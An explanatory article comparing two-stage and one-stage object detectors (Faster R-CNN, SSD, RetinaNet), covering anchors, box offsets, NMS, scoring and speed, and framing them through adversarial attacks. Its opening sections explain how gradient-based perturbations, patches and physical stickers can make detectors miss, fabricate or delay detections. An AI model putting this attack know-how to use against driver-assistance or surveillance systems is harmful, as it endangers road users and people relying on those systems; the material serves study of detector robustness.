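# Two-stage and one-stage object detectors: how region proposals and default boxes change what an attacker can do

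## What does an object detector report, and what counts as an attack on it?

An object detector finds the objects in an image and labels each one. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to locate pedestrians and other vehicles, and surveillance systems use them to locate people. Most current detectors are neural networks of one of two designs. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first selects candidate regions, then classifies and refines each one. A one-stage detector, such as SSD or YOLO, predicts classes and boxes for all positions in one pass. An attacker can cause either design to make mistakes by altering its input, sometimes so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation.

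### From pixels to boxes

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a colour image as an array of numbers with three axes: row, column and colour channel. In the common 8-bit format, each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255. A 640 by 640 pixel image with three colour channels contains about 1.2 million numbers, and an attacker who controls the image can change any of them.

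An object detector outputs a list of entries, each with four numbers for a box (for instance the position of its top-left corner, its height and its width), a class such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Some detectors add an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any class (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). The software then drops every entry whose confidence is below a threshold that an engineer sets. If the threshold is 0.5 and the highest-scoring box around a pedestrian has a confidence of 0.49, the rest of the system receives no box for that pedestrian.

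A detector first passes the image through its backbone, a network usually pretrained on image classification. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are coarser grids in which each cell holds numbers describing the image around its position. The remaining layers compute classes and boxes from these maps.

Each value in a feature map depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that a pixel outside this field has no effect on the value, and show that the influence of pixels inside it falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. This happens because a central pixel can influence the value along many paths through the network, and a pixel near the edge along very few. In their simplest case, a stack of n layers that each combine k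 by k neighbouring values with equal weights, the receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide and the standard deviation of the bell curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With twenty layers and k = 3, the field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95 percent of the influence along one axis comes from the middle 15. Real backbones also shrink the image between layers, which widens both the field and the bell curve, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field, the region where pixels have a non-negligible influence, can grow during training. For an attacker, the position of a change can therefore matter as much as its size.

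### Overlapping boxes

Detectors tend to produce several boxes for the same object. To clean these up, engineers need a measure of how closely two boxes coincide, and the usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the shift is 50 pixels, half of each box still overlaps the other, but the IoU is only 5,000 / 15,000 = 0.33.

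Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure to delete duplicates. In the greedy version, which *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) describes as the most popular, the software takes the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it beyond a set threshold (0.5, say), and repeats with what remains. Here are five "car" boxes, all 100 by 100 pixels and all at the same height in the image:

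| Box | Left edge | Confidence | IoU with A | IoU with C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | – | 0.25 | kept |
| B | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | – | deleted in round 1 |
| C | 60 | 0.70 | 0.25 | – | kept |
| D | 80 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.67 | deleted in round 2 |
| E | 300 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | kept |

NMS first keeps box A, which has the highest confidence, and deletes B. C has the highest confidence of the remaining boxes, so NMS keeps it and deletes D. NMS also keeps E despite its low confidence, because E overlaps no other box, and it would do so whether or not there is a car there. NMS is known to work poorly in crowded scenes. If C began at pixel 30, its IoU with A would be 0.54, and NMS would delete C even if it marked a second car parked close to the first.

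The number of comparisons also depends on how the boxes overlap. These five boxes needed six comparisons, but they would have needed ten if none had overlapped. A thousand boxes without overlaps need 499,500. Engineers can reduce this number by discarding low-confidence boxes before NMS, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests. NMS-free detectors are trained to output one box per object, so they skip this step.

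### Scoring a detector

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. A prediction counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the hand-drawn box reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the detector found. If a street scene contains ten cars and the detector gives eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6.

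With a lower confidence threshold, the detector reports more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Plotting precision against recall for one class gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP) for that class. The mean of the APs over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

These measures depend on the IoU threshold, which benchmarks set differently. Some use 0.5 alone. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) explains that the COCO benchmark, a large collection of everyday photographs, averages the result over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose a detector finds every object and reports no false ones, but places every box with an IoU of 0.67, like A and B above. At a threshold of 0.5, its mAP is 100 percent. Averaged over the ten thresholds, it is 40 percent, because the boxes pass at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65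 and fail at the other six. No fixed factor converts one figure into the other, because the gap depends on how tightly the boxes fit. The names also vary. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for the average over thresholds, while COCO users often write "AP" and "mAP" for the same thing. A drop in mAP under attack is meaningful only when compared with a clean score computed in the same way.

mAP can also miss an attack. The curve ranks boxes by confidence, so a hundred phantom boxes (detections with no object behind them) leave the area unchanged as long as each scores lower than every correct box. The operator of a surveillance camera would still see a screen full of ghosts. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly list the rates of missed and of falsely detected objects as separate measures of an attack's effect.

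### A perturbation is the answer to an optimisation problem

Write x for the image, δ for the perturbation and L for a loss, a number that measures how far the detector's output is from what the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

the δ that minimises L(x + δ), with δ no larger than ε.

The loss determines what the attack tries to achieve, and the limit ε determines how much it may change the image. Papers most often limit each pixel value separately. A limit of 8/255 means that each colour value may change by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3 percent of the range. The limit is written as a fraction because software rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1. All 1.2 million values may change at once, so this kind of limit restricts how visible the change is at any one point but not how much of the image changes. Other papers limit the combined size of all changes or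 the number of pixels changed, and results under different kinds of limit are not directly comparable.

How does the attacker find a good δ among so many possibilities? The standard tool is the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value goes up a little. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, in order to reduce errors. An attack leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient with respect to the image. In the fast gradient sign method the attacker takes the loss from the detector's own training, which is low when the output is right, and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction increases it:

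x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" reduces each of its entries to +1 or −1. With ε at 8/255, a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 if the gradient there is positive and 112 if it is negative. If the attacker wants to minimise the loss instead, the plus becomes a minus.

One such step can do a lot of damage because its small effects on the loss add up. To a first approximation, it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, and no term in that sum is negative. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel, because about as many of them lower the loss as raise it. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early review of machine-learning security, cites a network for reading handwritten digits that misclassified 89.4 percent of images altered in this way.

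Several small steps usually work better than one large one because the gradient changes as the image changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes the standard version, projected gradient descent, which brings the image back inside the limit after every step. *Fluently Lying* (2026) used this method to test detectors with limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Its loss was the sum of all detection confidences, which the attack reduced in ten steps, each a quarter of the limit.

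A detector's tolerance of ordinary disturbances such as noise is weak evidence that it will withstand an attack that uses a computed perturbation. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) tested both on Faster R-CNN with driving images. Every adversarial attack reduced average precision further as its strength rose from 0.25 to 16, while two non-adversarial disturbances had no effect up to strength 4 and only a slight effect above it.

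### What the attacker knows and can touch

Interpreting an attack result requires knowing its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. The main reason to study this setting, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is that it tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can send the model many inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker can also try a transfer attack, computing a perturbation on a different model in the hope that it also works on the target. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

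Black-box attacks on detectors can be much weaker than the white-box literature might suggest. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) tested a method for removing detections using queries alone. The method succeeded in 4.4 percent of cases under a limit on the combined size of the change, and in 16 percent when it could instead change half a percent of the pixels freely. According to NIST, detectors are harder targets than image classifiers partly because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes at once, while a classifier gives a single answer.

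Attacks also differ in which part of the image they change. A whole-image perturbation changes every pixel slightly, while a patch stays within one area but can usually take any colour there. A 64 by 64 pixel patch covers 1 percent of a 640 by 640 image, and people can generally see it. Patches are naturally limited by area, whereas a limit of 8/255 applies to the change in each pixel, so the two can't be compared directly for strength.

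In a digital test, the researcher edits the image file before it enters the network. In a physical test, the perturbation is a printed sticker or a picture on a screen, and a camera has to capture it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and distance, angle and light all change what the camera records. Researchers compensate by optimising the average loss over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation. A perturbation that works digitally may still fail on the street, so a digital success rate is best read as a result for the network alone, without the camera.

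### What the attacker may want

An attacker can remove a detection by pushing its confidence below the threshold, or create a false one by raising the confidence of a box over empty background. The attacker can also change an object's class while leaving its box in place, so that the detector reports a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or shift or resize the box without changing the class. If the shift is large enough, the scoring rules count it as two errors, a false detection and a missed object.

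Different fields have their own names for these aims. Nguyen and colleagues use the terms object vanishing, fabrication and miscategorisation. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists hiding, appearance and move-in or move-out attacks. For camera operators, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) adds a harm that occurs after detection, when a tracker following people from frame to frame mistakenly assigns one person's identity to another.

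All four are attacks on integrity, meaning that the output is wrong. An attacker may instead target availability by trying to delay the system, for instance by flooding NMS with boxes that do not overlap. These boxes may also be wrong, but the harm comes from the time they take to process. Researchers also study delay attacks outside object detection, and *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys them across several domains. The two categories can overlap. Papernot and colleagues give the example of images that make an autonomous vehicle stop at once and block a motorway, even though the model runs at normal speed.

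### The attack surface

Papernot and colleagues define the attack surface of a machine-learning system across its whole pipeline, which runs from the sensor to the digital input, the model and the resulting action. For a detector, this surface consists of the inputs, computations and outputs through which an attacker can pursue any of the five aims. The inputs are the scene in front of the camera and the image file. The computations include the backbone, the layers that score and shape the boxes, and NMS if the detector uses it. The outputs are the list of detections and the time it arrives.

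The attacks considered here change only the input image, not the trained weights. They affect every later step through the pixels, so what they can accomplish depends on what those steps are. A two-stage detector, unlike a one-stage detector, produces a list of candidate regions that a second network must then process.

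## How do region proposals differ from default boxes?

In Faster R-CNN, a small network computes a set of candidate regions for each image, usually about 300, called region proposals. SSD skips this step and directly predicts a class for each of 8,732 default boxes, whose positions and shapes are the same for every image. Faster R-CNN also starts from preset boxes, though, and both detectors adjust their boxes with the same formulas.

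### From R-CNN to Faster R-CNN

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, which began the two-stage line of detectors. R-CNN combined two existing parts, a hand-written algorithm called selective search and a neural network for classifying images. Selective search merged neighbouring patches of similar pixels into about 2,000 regions per image. R-CNN then stretched each region to 227 by 227 pixels, ran the network on it and scored the result for every class. On PASCAL VOC 2010, a benchmark with 20 object classes, it reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 53.7 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for an earlier system that used the same regions with hand-designed features.

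R-CNN ran the whole network once per region, although the regions overlap heavily. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) removed this repetition by running the backbone once per image and having the second stage cut each region's features out of the shared feature map. Selective search then took up most of the running time, so *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a region proposal network (RPN), which computes proposals from the same feature map. Because the proposals now come from a neural network, an attacker can use its gradient to find out how to change them.

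### Anchor boxes

Suppose a street photograph is 1000 by 600 pixels and contains one car. The car's true box is 330 pixels wide and 150 high, and its centre is at (510, 300), measured in pixels from the left and top edges.

Ren and colleagues used VGG-16, a 16-layer classification network, as one of their backbones. Its last shared feature map has one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, so the map for this photograph is about 60 by 40 cells, or 2,400 positions. The RPN slides over the map, and at each position it turns a window of 3 by 3 cells into 512 numbers. It uses these to compute its outputs for nine anchor boxes centred on that position.

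The nine anchors combine three areas (128², 256² and 512² pixels) with three shapes (square, twice as wide as high, and twice as high as wide). The photograph therefore has about 2,400 × 9 = 21,600 anchors. The RPN computes six numbers for each anchor. Two are scores for "object" and "background", which together give the objectness score, and four are offsets that adjust the box. The RPN applies the same weights at every position, so if the car moves 16 pixels to the right, the RPN produces much the same outputs one cell further along.

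A window of 3 by 3 cells has a receptive field of 228 by 228 pixels, but the largest square anchor measures 512 by 512, so the RPN has to predict a large object's outline from its middle alone. Ren and colleagues argue that this is feasible because the middle often gives a rough idea of the object's extent.

### Box offsets

The offsets go back to R-CNN. Write x and y for the centre of a box, w and h for its width and height, and add an "a" for the anchor. The four offsets are then

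t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a  t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a

t_w = log(w / w_a)  t_h = log(h / h_a)

The first two offsets express the shift as a fraction of the anchor's size, so the same value moves a large box farther than a small one. With the logarithm, doubling and halving a width give equal and opposite offsets (+0.69 and −0.69), and no offset can produce a negative width.

To turn offsets back into a box, the software reverses the formulas: x = x_a + w_a · t_x and w = w_a · exp(t_w), and likewise for y and h. Suppose the anchor is the wide one with an area of 256² pixels, centred at (496, 304), and the RPN outputs the offsets 0.04, −0.02, −0.09 and −0.19:

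| | Anchor | Offset | Calculation | Decoded box | True box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, x | 496 | 0.04 | 496 + 362 × 0.04 | 510 | 510 |
| Centre, y | 304 | −0.02 | 304 − 181 × 0.02 | 300 | 300 |
| Width | 362 | −0.09 | 362 × 0.914 | 331 | 330 |
| Height | 181 | −0.19 | 181 × 0.827 | 150 | 150 |

Small changes in these outputs can move a box a long way. Adding 0.5 to t_x would shift this box by 181 pixels, more than half the length of the car.

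Huang, Rathod and colleagues (2016) note in *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* that implementations typically multiply the two position offsets by 10 and the two size offsets by 5, even when the papers describing the detectors don't mention it. The network then learns to output 0.4 instead of 0.04 for the horizontal shift, and the software divides by 10 before decoding.

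### How the RPN learns to propose

During training, the software labels each anchor by its IoU with the hand-drawn boxes. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with some object is above 0.7. The anchor with the highest IoU for an object also counts, so that no object goes without a match. An anchor counts as background if it is not already an object and its IoU with every object is below 0.3. Training ignores the rest. Four of the nine anchors centred at (496, 304) illustrate the rule:

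| Anchor | Width × height | IoU with the car | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256², wide | 362 × 181 | 0.76 | object |
| 256², square | 256 × 256 | 0.50 | ignored |
| 128², tall | 91 × 181 | 0.26 | background |
| 512², square | 512 × 512 | 0.19 | background |

The tall anchor lies in the middle of the car and contains little besides the car, yet it counts as background. The objectness score therefore depends on both what the anchor contains and how well it fits an object.

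A region proposal need not fit its object closely. Zhou, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) point out in *Probabilistic two-stage detection* that the low IoU threshold for background favours recall over precision. Training does not lower the score of an anchor with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.7, so many boxes around part of an object score highly. This is tolerable in a first stage because the second stage can reject a poor proposal but cannot recover a missing one.

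The training loss has two parts, one for the label and one for the box:

L = (1/N_cls) Σ L_cls(p, p\*) + λ (1/N_reg) Σ p\* · L_reg(t, t\*)

Here p is the predicted objectness score of an anchor and p\* is its label, 1 for object and 0 for background. L_cls is the negative logarithm of the probability that the RPN assigns to the correct label. L_reg compares the predicted offsets t with the true offsets t\* using the smooth L1 function. For a difference d, smooth L1 equals 0.5d² if d is between −1 and 1, and |d| − 0.5 otherwise, which keeps a few very wrong boxes from dominating training. The factor p\* makes the L_reg term zero for background anchors, since they have no correct box.

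Ren and colleagues set N_cls to 256, N_reg to about 2,400 and λ to 10, which gives the two parts of the loss weights of 1/256 and about 1/240. Each training step uses 256 anchors chosen at random from one image, at most half of them object anchors, because background would dominate if all anchors were used. They also exclude anchors that cross the edge of the image, because training did not converge with them included. This leaves about 6,000 anchors to choose from.

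### From 21,600 anchors to 300 proposals

When the trained detector runs, the RPN scores and decodes all 21,600 anchors, including those that cross the image's edge, and clips the resulting boxes to the image. NMS then removes every box whose IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.7. About 2,000 remain, and the 300 with the highest objectness scores go on to the second stage. Because the RPN doesn't distinguish between classes, this round of NMS can delete a box around a bicycle and keep a very similar box around its rider.

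Ren and colleagues tested how much the scores and the offsets each contribute. They kept one second stage fixed and changed only the proposals it received, using PASCAL VOC 2007 and a smaller backbone. With the 300 best proposals, mAP was 56.8 percent. Without the offsets, when the second stage received plain anchors, it fell to 52.1. The 100 best proposals gave 55.1, while 100 chosen at random gave 44.6. With 1,000 random proposals, though, mAP was 55.8, almost the same as with the 1,000 best, so the objectness scores matter mainly because the list is short.

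### What the second stage does

The second stage needs an input of fixed size, but proposals vary in size. Fast R-CNN solved this with region-of-interest pooling. The proposal around the car covers about 21 by 9 cells of the shared feature map. The software divides this area into a 7 by 7 grid and, for each channel, keeps the largest value in each section of the grid. A proposal around a distant pedestrian also becomes a 7 by 7 block.

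From this block, further layers compute a probability for each class and one for background, plus four offsets for each class. With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, that makes 21 probabilities and 80 offsets per proposal. The software decodes the offsets as before, but applies them to the proposal instead of the anchor, so Faster R-CNN adjusts every box twice. A final round of NMS, run separately for each class, produces the list of detections.

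The loss of the second stage also has two parts:

L = −log p_u + λ [u ≥ 1] L_loc(t_u, v)

Here u is the correct class, with 0 for background, and p_u is the probability that the second stage assigns to it. L_loc is the smooth L1 loss between the predicted offsets for that class, t_u, and the true ones, v. The bracket equals 1 for a real object and 0 for background, like p\* in the RPN's loss. Girshick set λ to 1. A proposal counts as an object if its IoU with a real object's box is at least 0.5. *Fast R-CNN* used proposals whose highest IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5 as background, and a quarter of the proposals in each training sample were objects. The loss has the same form as in the first stage, with proposals instead of anchors, as Huang and colleagues observe.

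### The same photograph in SSD300

In *SSD*, Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015) dropped the proposals and the pooling. Their smaller model, SSD300, first resizes every image to 300 by 300 pixels. The street photograph shrinks to 30 percent of its width but 50 percent of its height, so the car measures 99 by 75 pixels, centred at (153, 150). Its width drops from 2.2 times its height to 1.3 times.

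SSD300 also uses VGG-16, but adds layers that shrink the feature map further, and it makes predictions from six maps instead of one. Fine maps have many cells and small default boxes, while coarse maps have few cells and large boxes. DagsHub's *ssd utils*, a published implementation, lists the widths of the six maps as 38, 19, 10, 5, 3 and 1 cells. Liu and colleagues place four default boxes at each cell of the finest map and the two coarsest, and six at each cell of the others:

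| Map, in cells | Boxes per cell | Default boxes | Scale | Side of the basic square, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 × 38 | 4 | 5,776 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 19 × 19 | 6 | 2,166 | 0.2 | 60 |
| 10 × 10 | 6 | 600 | 0.375 | 113 |
| 5 × 5 | 6 | 150 | 0.55 | 165 |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 36 | 0.725 | 218 |
| 1 × 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 270 |
| Total | | 8,732 | | |

The scale is the side of the basic square as a share of the image. For m maps, numbered k = 1 to m from fine to coarse, it is

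s_k = s_min + (s_max − s_min)(k − 1)/(m − 1)

with s_min = 0.2 and s_max = 0.9. Liu and colleagues set the finest map to 0.1 separately, and the table applies the formula to the other five. A default box with aspect ratio a has width s√a and height s/√a, where a can be 1, 2, 3, 1/2 or 1/3. A second, slightly larger square, with scale √(s_k · s_(k+1)), brings the number to six. The maps with four boxes per cell leave out the ratios 3 and 1/3.

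Two thirds of the default boxes lie on the finest map, but even these are large for distant objects. A 30-pixel square in the resized image covers 100 by 60 pixels of the photograph. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high in the photograph measures 6 by 25 after resizing. Liu and colleagues found that SSD performed much worse on small objects than on large ones. For the COCO benchmark, where objects tend to be smaller, they reduced the smallest scale to 0.07. When developers at PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, rebuilt the model for COCO, they found that copying the original software's box layout was crucial for small objects, although the SSD paper does not describe that layout.

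SSD uses filters that cover 3 by 3 cells to compute four offsets for each default box and a score for every class, including background. With the PASCAL VOC classes, that is 25 numbers per box, or 218,300 for the image. The software then drops all scores below 0.01, runs NMS for each class with a threshold of 0.45, and keeps at most 200 detections.

To test whether all six maps were necessary, Liu and colleagues also removed maps one after another, adding boxes to the remaining ones to keep the total similar. mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 stayed close to 74 percent with four or more maps, but was only 62.4 percent when all boxes were on the 19 by 19 map. Spreading boxes over maps of different resolutions therefore matters more than the total number of boxes.

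### How SSD learns from its default boxes

SSD first matches each object to the default box with the highest IoU, then to every other box whose IoU with the object exceeds 0.5. All remaining boxes are background. For the car, the best match is the larger square on the 19 by 19 map, which measures 82 by 82 pixels and has an IoU of 0.77. The best match in Faster R-CNN was a wide anchor, and the difference comes entirely from the resizing. The basic 60-pixel square at the same cell lies inside the car but has an IoU of only 0.48, so SSD counts it as background, while the RPN's rule would have ignored it.

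The loss again combines classification and position:

L = (1/N)(L_conf + α L_loc)

N is the number of matched boxes and α is 1. L_loc is the smooth L1 loss on the same four offsets as in Faster R-CNN. L_conf is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. L_conf covers all 20 classes and background, whereas the RPN distinguishes only object from background.

Nearly all of the 8,732 boxes are background, so SSD also has to limit their influence. It uses hard negative mining, which keeps only the background boxes with the highest loss, at most three for each matched box, instead of sampling at random. If six default boxes match the car, the training step uses the 18 highest-loss background boxes and discards the other 8,708.

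The two detectors also treat boxes that cross the image edge differently in training. When Liu and colleagues left these boxes out, as Ren and colleagues had done, SSD300's mAP fell from 74.3 to 63.4 percent. They suspect that too few large boxes remained to cover large objects.

### An RPN is a one-stage detector with two classes

An RPN predicts scores and offsets for all its preset boxes in one pass, as a one-stage detector does, but it distinguishes only "object" from "background". Huang and colleagues therefore count the RPN among SSD-like architectures, and Liu and colleagues, who introduced SSD, call the two very similar. Building on this similarity, Zhou and colleagues replaced the RPN with full one-stage detectors. Their first stage needed to pass on only 256 proposals, compared with 1,000 for the usual RPN, and the combined detectors were more accurate than the one-stage and two-stage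 models they came from.

The designs therefore differ in what happens after the first pass. Faster R-CNN filters the boxes before classifying them, and only 300 of 21,600 (1.4 percent) reach the second stage. If none of those 300 covers the pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the output, however well the second stage recognises people. SSD computes class scores for every default box before discarding any.

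Faster R-CNN also classifies each surviving box a second time, using features from the whole proposed region, whereas SSD uses a fixed-size window around one cell. In a standard two-stage detector, the objectness score decides whether a box enters the list, but Zhou and colleagues explain that the final confidence comes from the second stage alone. If a proposal has an objectness score of 0.3 and the second stage assigns a probability of 0.9 to "car", the detector reports 0.9. Zhou and colleagues multiply the two numbers instead, which would give 0.27.

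To create a phantom box in Faster R-CNN, an attacker has to get a region onto the proposal list and make the second stage assign it a class. In SSD, the attacker only has to raise one class score. Both stages of Faster R-CNN use the same feature map, so one perturbation can influence both, and the second requirement does not by itself make Faster R-CNN twice as hard to attack.

Ren and colleagues tested how much proposals contribute to accuracy by building a one-stage version of their own system, replacing its 300 proposals with about 20,000 fixed windows. mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 fell from 58.7 to 53.8 percent. Both versions pooled features from their boxes, so the experiment measures the value of selecting and adjusting boxes beforehand, not the value of pooling. One-stage detectors can score higher than this version did. When both detectors had a stronger backbone and more training data,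 SSD300 reached 74.3 percent on the same benchmark and Faster R-CNN reached 73.2. Randomly cropping and rescaling the training images added 8.8 points to SSD's score, and Faster R-CNN did not use that method. Liu and colleagues suspect that the second adjustment of each box still helps Faster R-CNN with small objects.

### Focal loss and the flood of background boxes

SSD discards most background boxes during training. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) keeps all of them and changes the loss instead. Its one-stage detector, RetinaNet, places nine anchors at each cell of five feature maps. For the 1000 by 600 photograph, this gives about 113,000 anchors. According to Zhou and colleagues, RetinaNet closely resembles an RPN with three changes: four layers before the output instead of one, stricter labels and the new loss.

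The usual classification loss is −log(p), where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. This loss is small for an easy box but never zero. Suppose 100,000 background anchors are classified correctly with p = 0.99, and 20 anchors on real objects are misclassified with p = 0.1. Each background anchor adds about 0.01 to the loss, so together they add about 1,000, while the 20 object anchors add about 46. Training would then mostly increase the detector's confidence that empty road is background.

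Focal loss multiplies each term by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log(p)

With γ = 2, the value that worked best, the factor is 0.0001 for each of the background anchors and 0.81 for each of the object anchors. The total loss from background anchors falls from about 1,000 to 0.1, while the total from object anchors falls only from 46 to 37. A background anchor that the detector mistakes for an object keeps most of its loss, so training concentrates on the difficult cases without discarding any anchor.

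Lin and colleagues compared focal loss with the alternatives on COCO. With the same network, the ordinary loss reached an AP of at most 31.1, even after they tuned the balance between object and background anchors, while focal loss reached 34.0. With a larger backbone, focal loss reached 36.0, the best form of hard example mining reached 32.8, and the mining variant with SSD's 3:1 ratio reached 31.1. Training broke down with the usual initial weights but succeeded when every anchor started with a probability of about 0.01 of being an object.

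The best RetinaNet in the main comparison by Lin and colleagues scored 40.8, while the best two-stage detector they listed scored 36.8. One-stage detectors had lagged largely because of how they handled background in training, and adding a proposal stage was not the only way to fix this. Other detectors have since been built on RetinaNet. One example in *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026) is R4, which finds rotated objects.

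Focal loss replaces the proposal stage only during training. At inference, RetinaNet still computes class scores for all roughly 113,000 anchors. It then keeps those with a confidence above 0.05, up to 1,000 from each of the five feature maps, and passes them to NMS.

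## Which design is faster, and does the division still hold?

In comparisons from 2015 and 2016, one-stage detectors ran several times faster than Faster R-CNN, but much of that gap came from their smaller input images. Since then, one-stage detectors have caught up in accuracy, and newer designs combine features of both types.

### Where the time goes

The running time of a detector is roughly the sum of four parts:

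T = T_backbone + T_dense + n · t_region + T_NMS

T_backbone is the time the backbone takes to compute the feature maps. T_dense is the time taken by the layers that make predictions at every position, such as the RPN in Faster R-CNN. The third term is the time the second stage takes to process n proposals, which is zero for a one-stage detector. T_NMS is the time taken by non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate detections at the end.

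Ren and colleagues timed Faster R-CNN with the VGG-16 backbone on a K40 graphics card. The backbone took 141 milliseconds (ms), the RPN took 10, and everything after that, including NMS, took 47. The total was 198 ms, or 5 images per second. With a smaller backbone, the total fell to 59 ms, or 17 images per second, so changing only the backbone made the same design more than three times as fast.

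The backbone also takes most of the network's time in SSD300, about 80 percent. Liu and colleagues measured 2.4 ms per image for all the layers they added to VGG-16 and 1.7 ms for NMS.

NMS can take a much larger share of the running time when the rest of the detector is fast. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the steps after the network, including NMS, ran on the CPU instead of the GPU and took about 40 ms, which limited even the fastest detector to 25 images per second. An attacker who wants to delay a detector might therefore target NMS.

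### The first speed comparisons

On PASCAL VOC 2007, Liu and colleagues reported 59 images per second for SSD300, 45 for YOLO and 7 for Faster R-CNN. YOLO's mAP was 63.4 percent, about ten points below the other two. SSD300 reached 59 by processing eight images at once, which uses a graphics card more efficiently. It reached 46 when processing one image at a time, as in the Faster R-CNN test.

The input sizes differed too. The following table lists four detectors that all used VGG-16 and processed one image at a time. The last column is the image area multiplied by the speed.

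| Detector | Input, in pixels | Images per second | mAP, % | Million pixels per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | about 1000 × 600 | 7 | 73.2 | 4.2 |
| YOLO with VGG-16 | 448 × 448 | 21 | 66.4 | 4.2 |
| SSD300 | 300 × 300 | 46 | 74.3 | 4.1 |
| SSD512 | 512 × 512 | 19 | 76.8 | 5.0 |

All four got through pixels at a similar rate. SSD300 was faster than Faster R-CNN largely because its images had less than a sixth as many pixels. Its achievement was to match the accuracy of Faster R-CNN at such a low resolution. (The YOLO model that reached 45 images per second had a lighter backbone.)

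Shrinking the image sometimes saves less time than this. When Huang and colleagues halved both the width and the height, running time fell by only 27 percent on average, and accuracy fell by 16 percent. Some of the computation, such as the second stage's work on each region, doesn't depend on image size.

### The cost of a region

A one-stage detector can be slower than a two-stage one. The one-stage version of Faster R-CNN that Ren and colleagues built was slower and less accurate than the original. It was slower because it ran the second-stage layers on all of its roughly 20,000 fixed windows. Using features from five image scales instead of one raised its mAP by only 0.1 points. This system imitated OverFeat, an earlier one-stage detector, so the result doesn't apply to SSD, which does far less work per box.

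The timings by Ren and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the cost per region. The steps after the proposals took 47 ms with up to 300 proposals from the RPN, and 174 ms with about 2,000 regions from selective search. The difference is 127 ms for 1,700 regions, or about 0.075 ms each. That leaves about 25 ms of those steps that does not depend on the number of regions. For the VGG-16 version, then,

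T(n) ≈ 141 + 10 + 25 + 0.075n = 176 + 0.075n ms

With 50 proposals, this calculation gives 180 ms, only 9 percent less than the measured 198 ms for 300. With 20,000 windows, it gives about 1.7 seconds. SSD300 takes only 2.4 ms to run the added layers for its 8,732 default boxes, or about 0.0003 ms per box. Part of this difference comes from a faster graphics card and from processing eight images at once, but most comes from SSD's small filters, which need far less computation per box than the second stage of Faster R-CNN.

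### What happens with fewer proposals?

Published speeds are hard to compare because research groups use different hardware, software and backbones. Huang and colleagues therefore rebuilt Faster R-CNN, SSD and a third design, R-FCN, in one software framework. They trained 147 configurations on COCO, combining these designs with six backbones and various image sizes. They timed every model on the same Titan X graphics card, one image at a time, and averaged the times over 500 images.

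SSD and R-FCN were faster on average. Faster R-CNN was more accurate but usually needed at least 100 ms per image. The fastest of the best-performing models, an SSD with a backbone designed for phones, had an mAP of 18.8 percent. The most accurate, a Faster R-CNN with the large Inception ResNet backbone, reached 35.6 percent but took nearly a second per image.

Faster R-CNN could run much faster with a shorter proposal list. With Inception ResNet, 50 proposals gave 96 percent of the accuracy of 300 in a third of the time. If F is the fixed cost and c the cost per region, a threefold difference means that

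F + 300c = 3(F + 50c), so F = 75c

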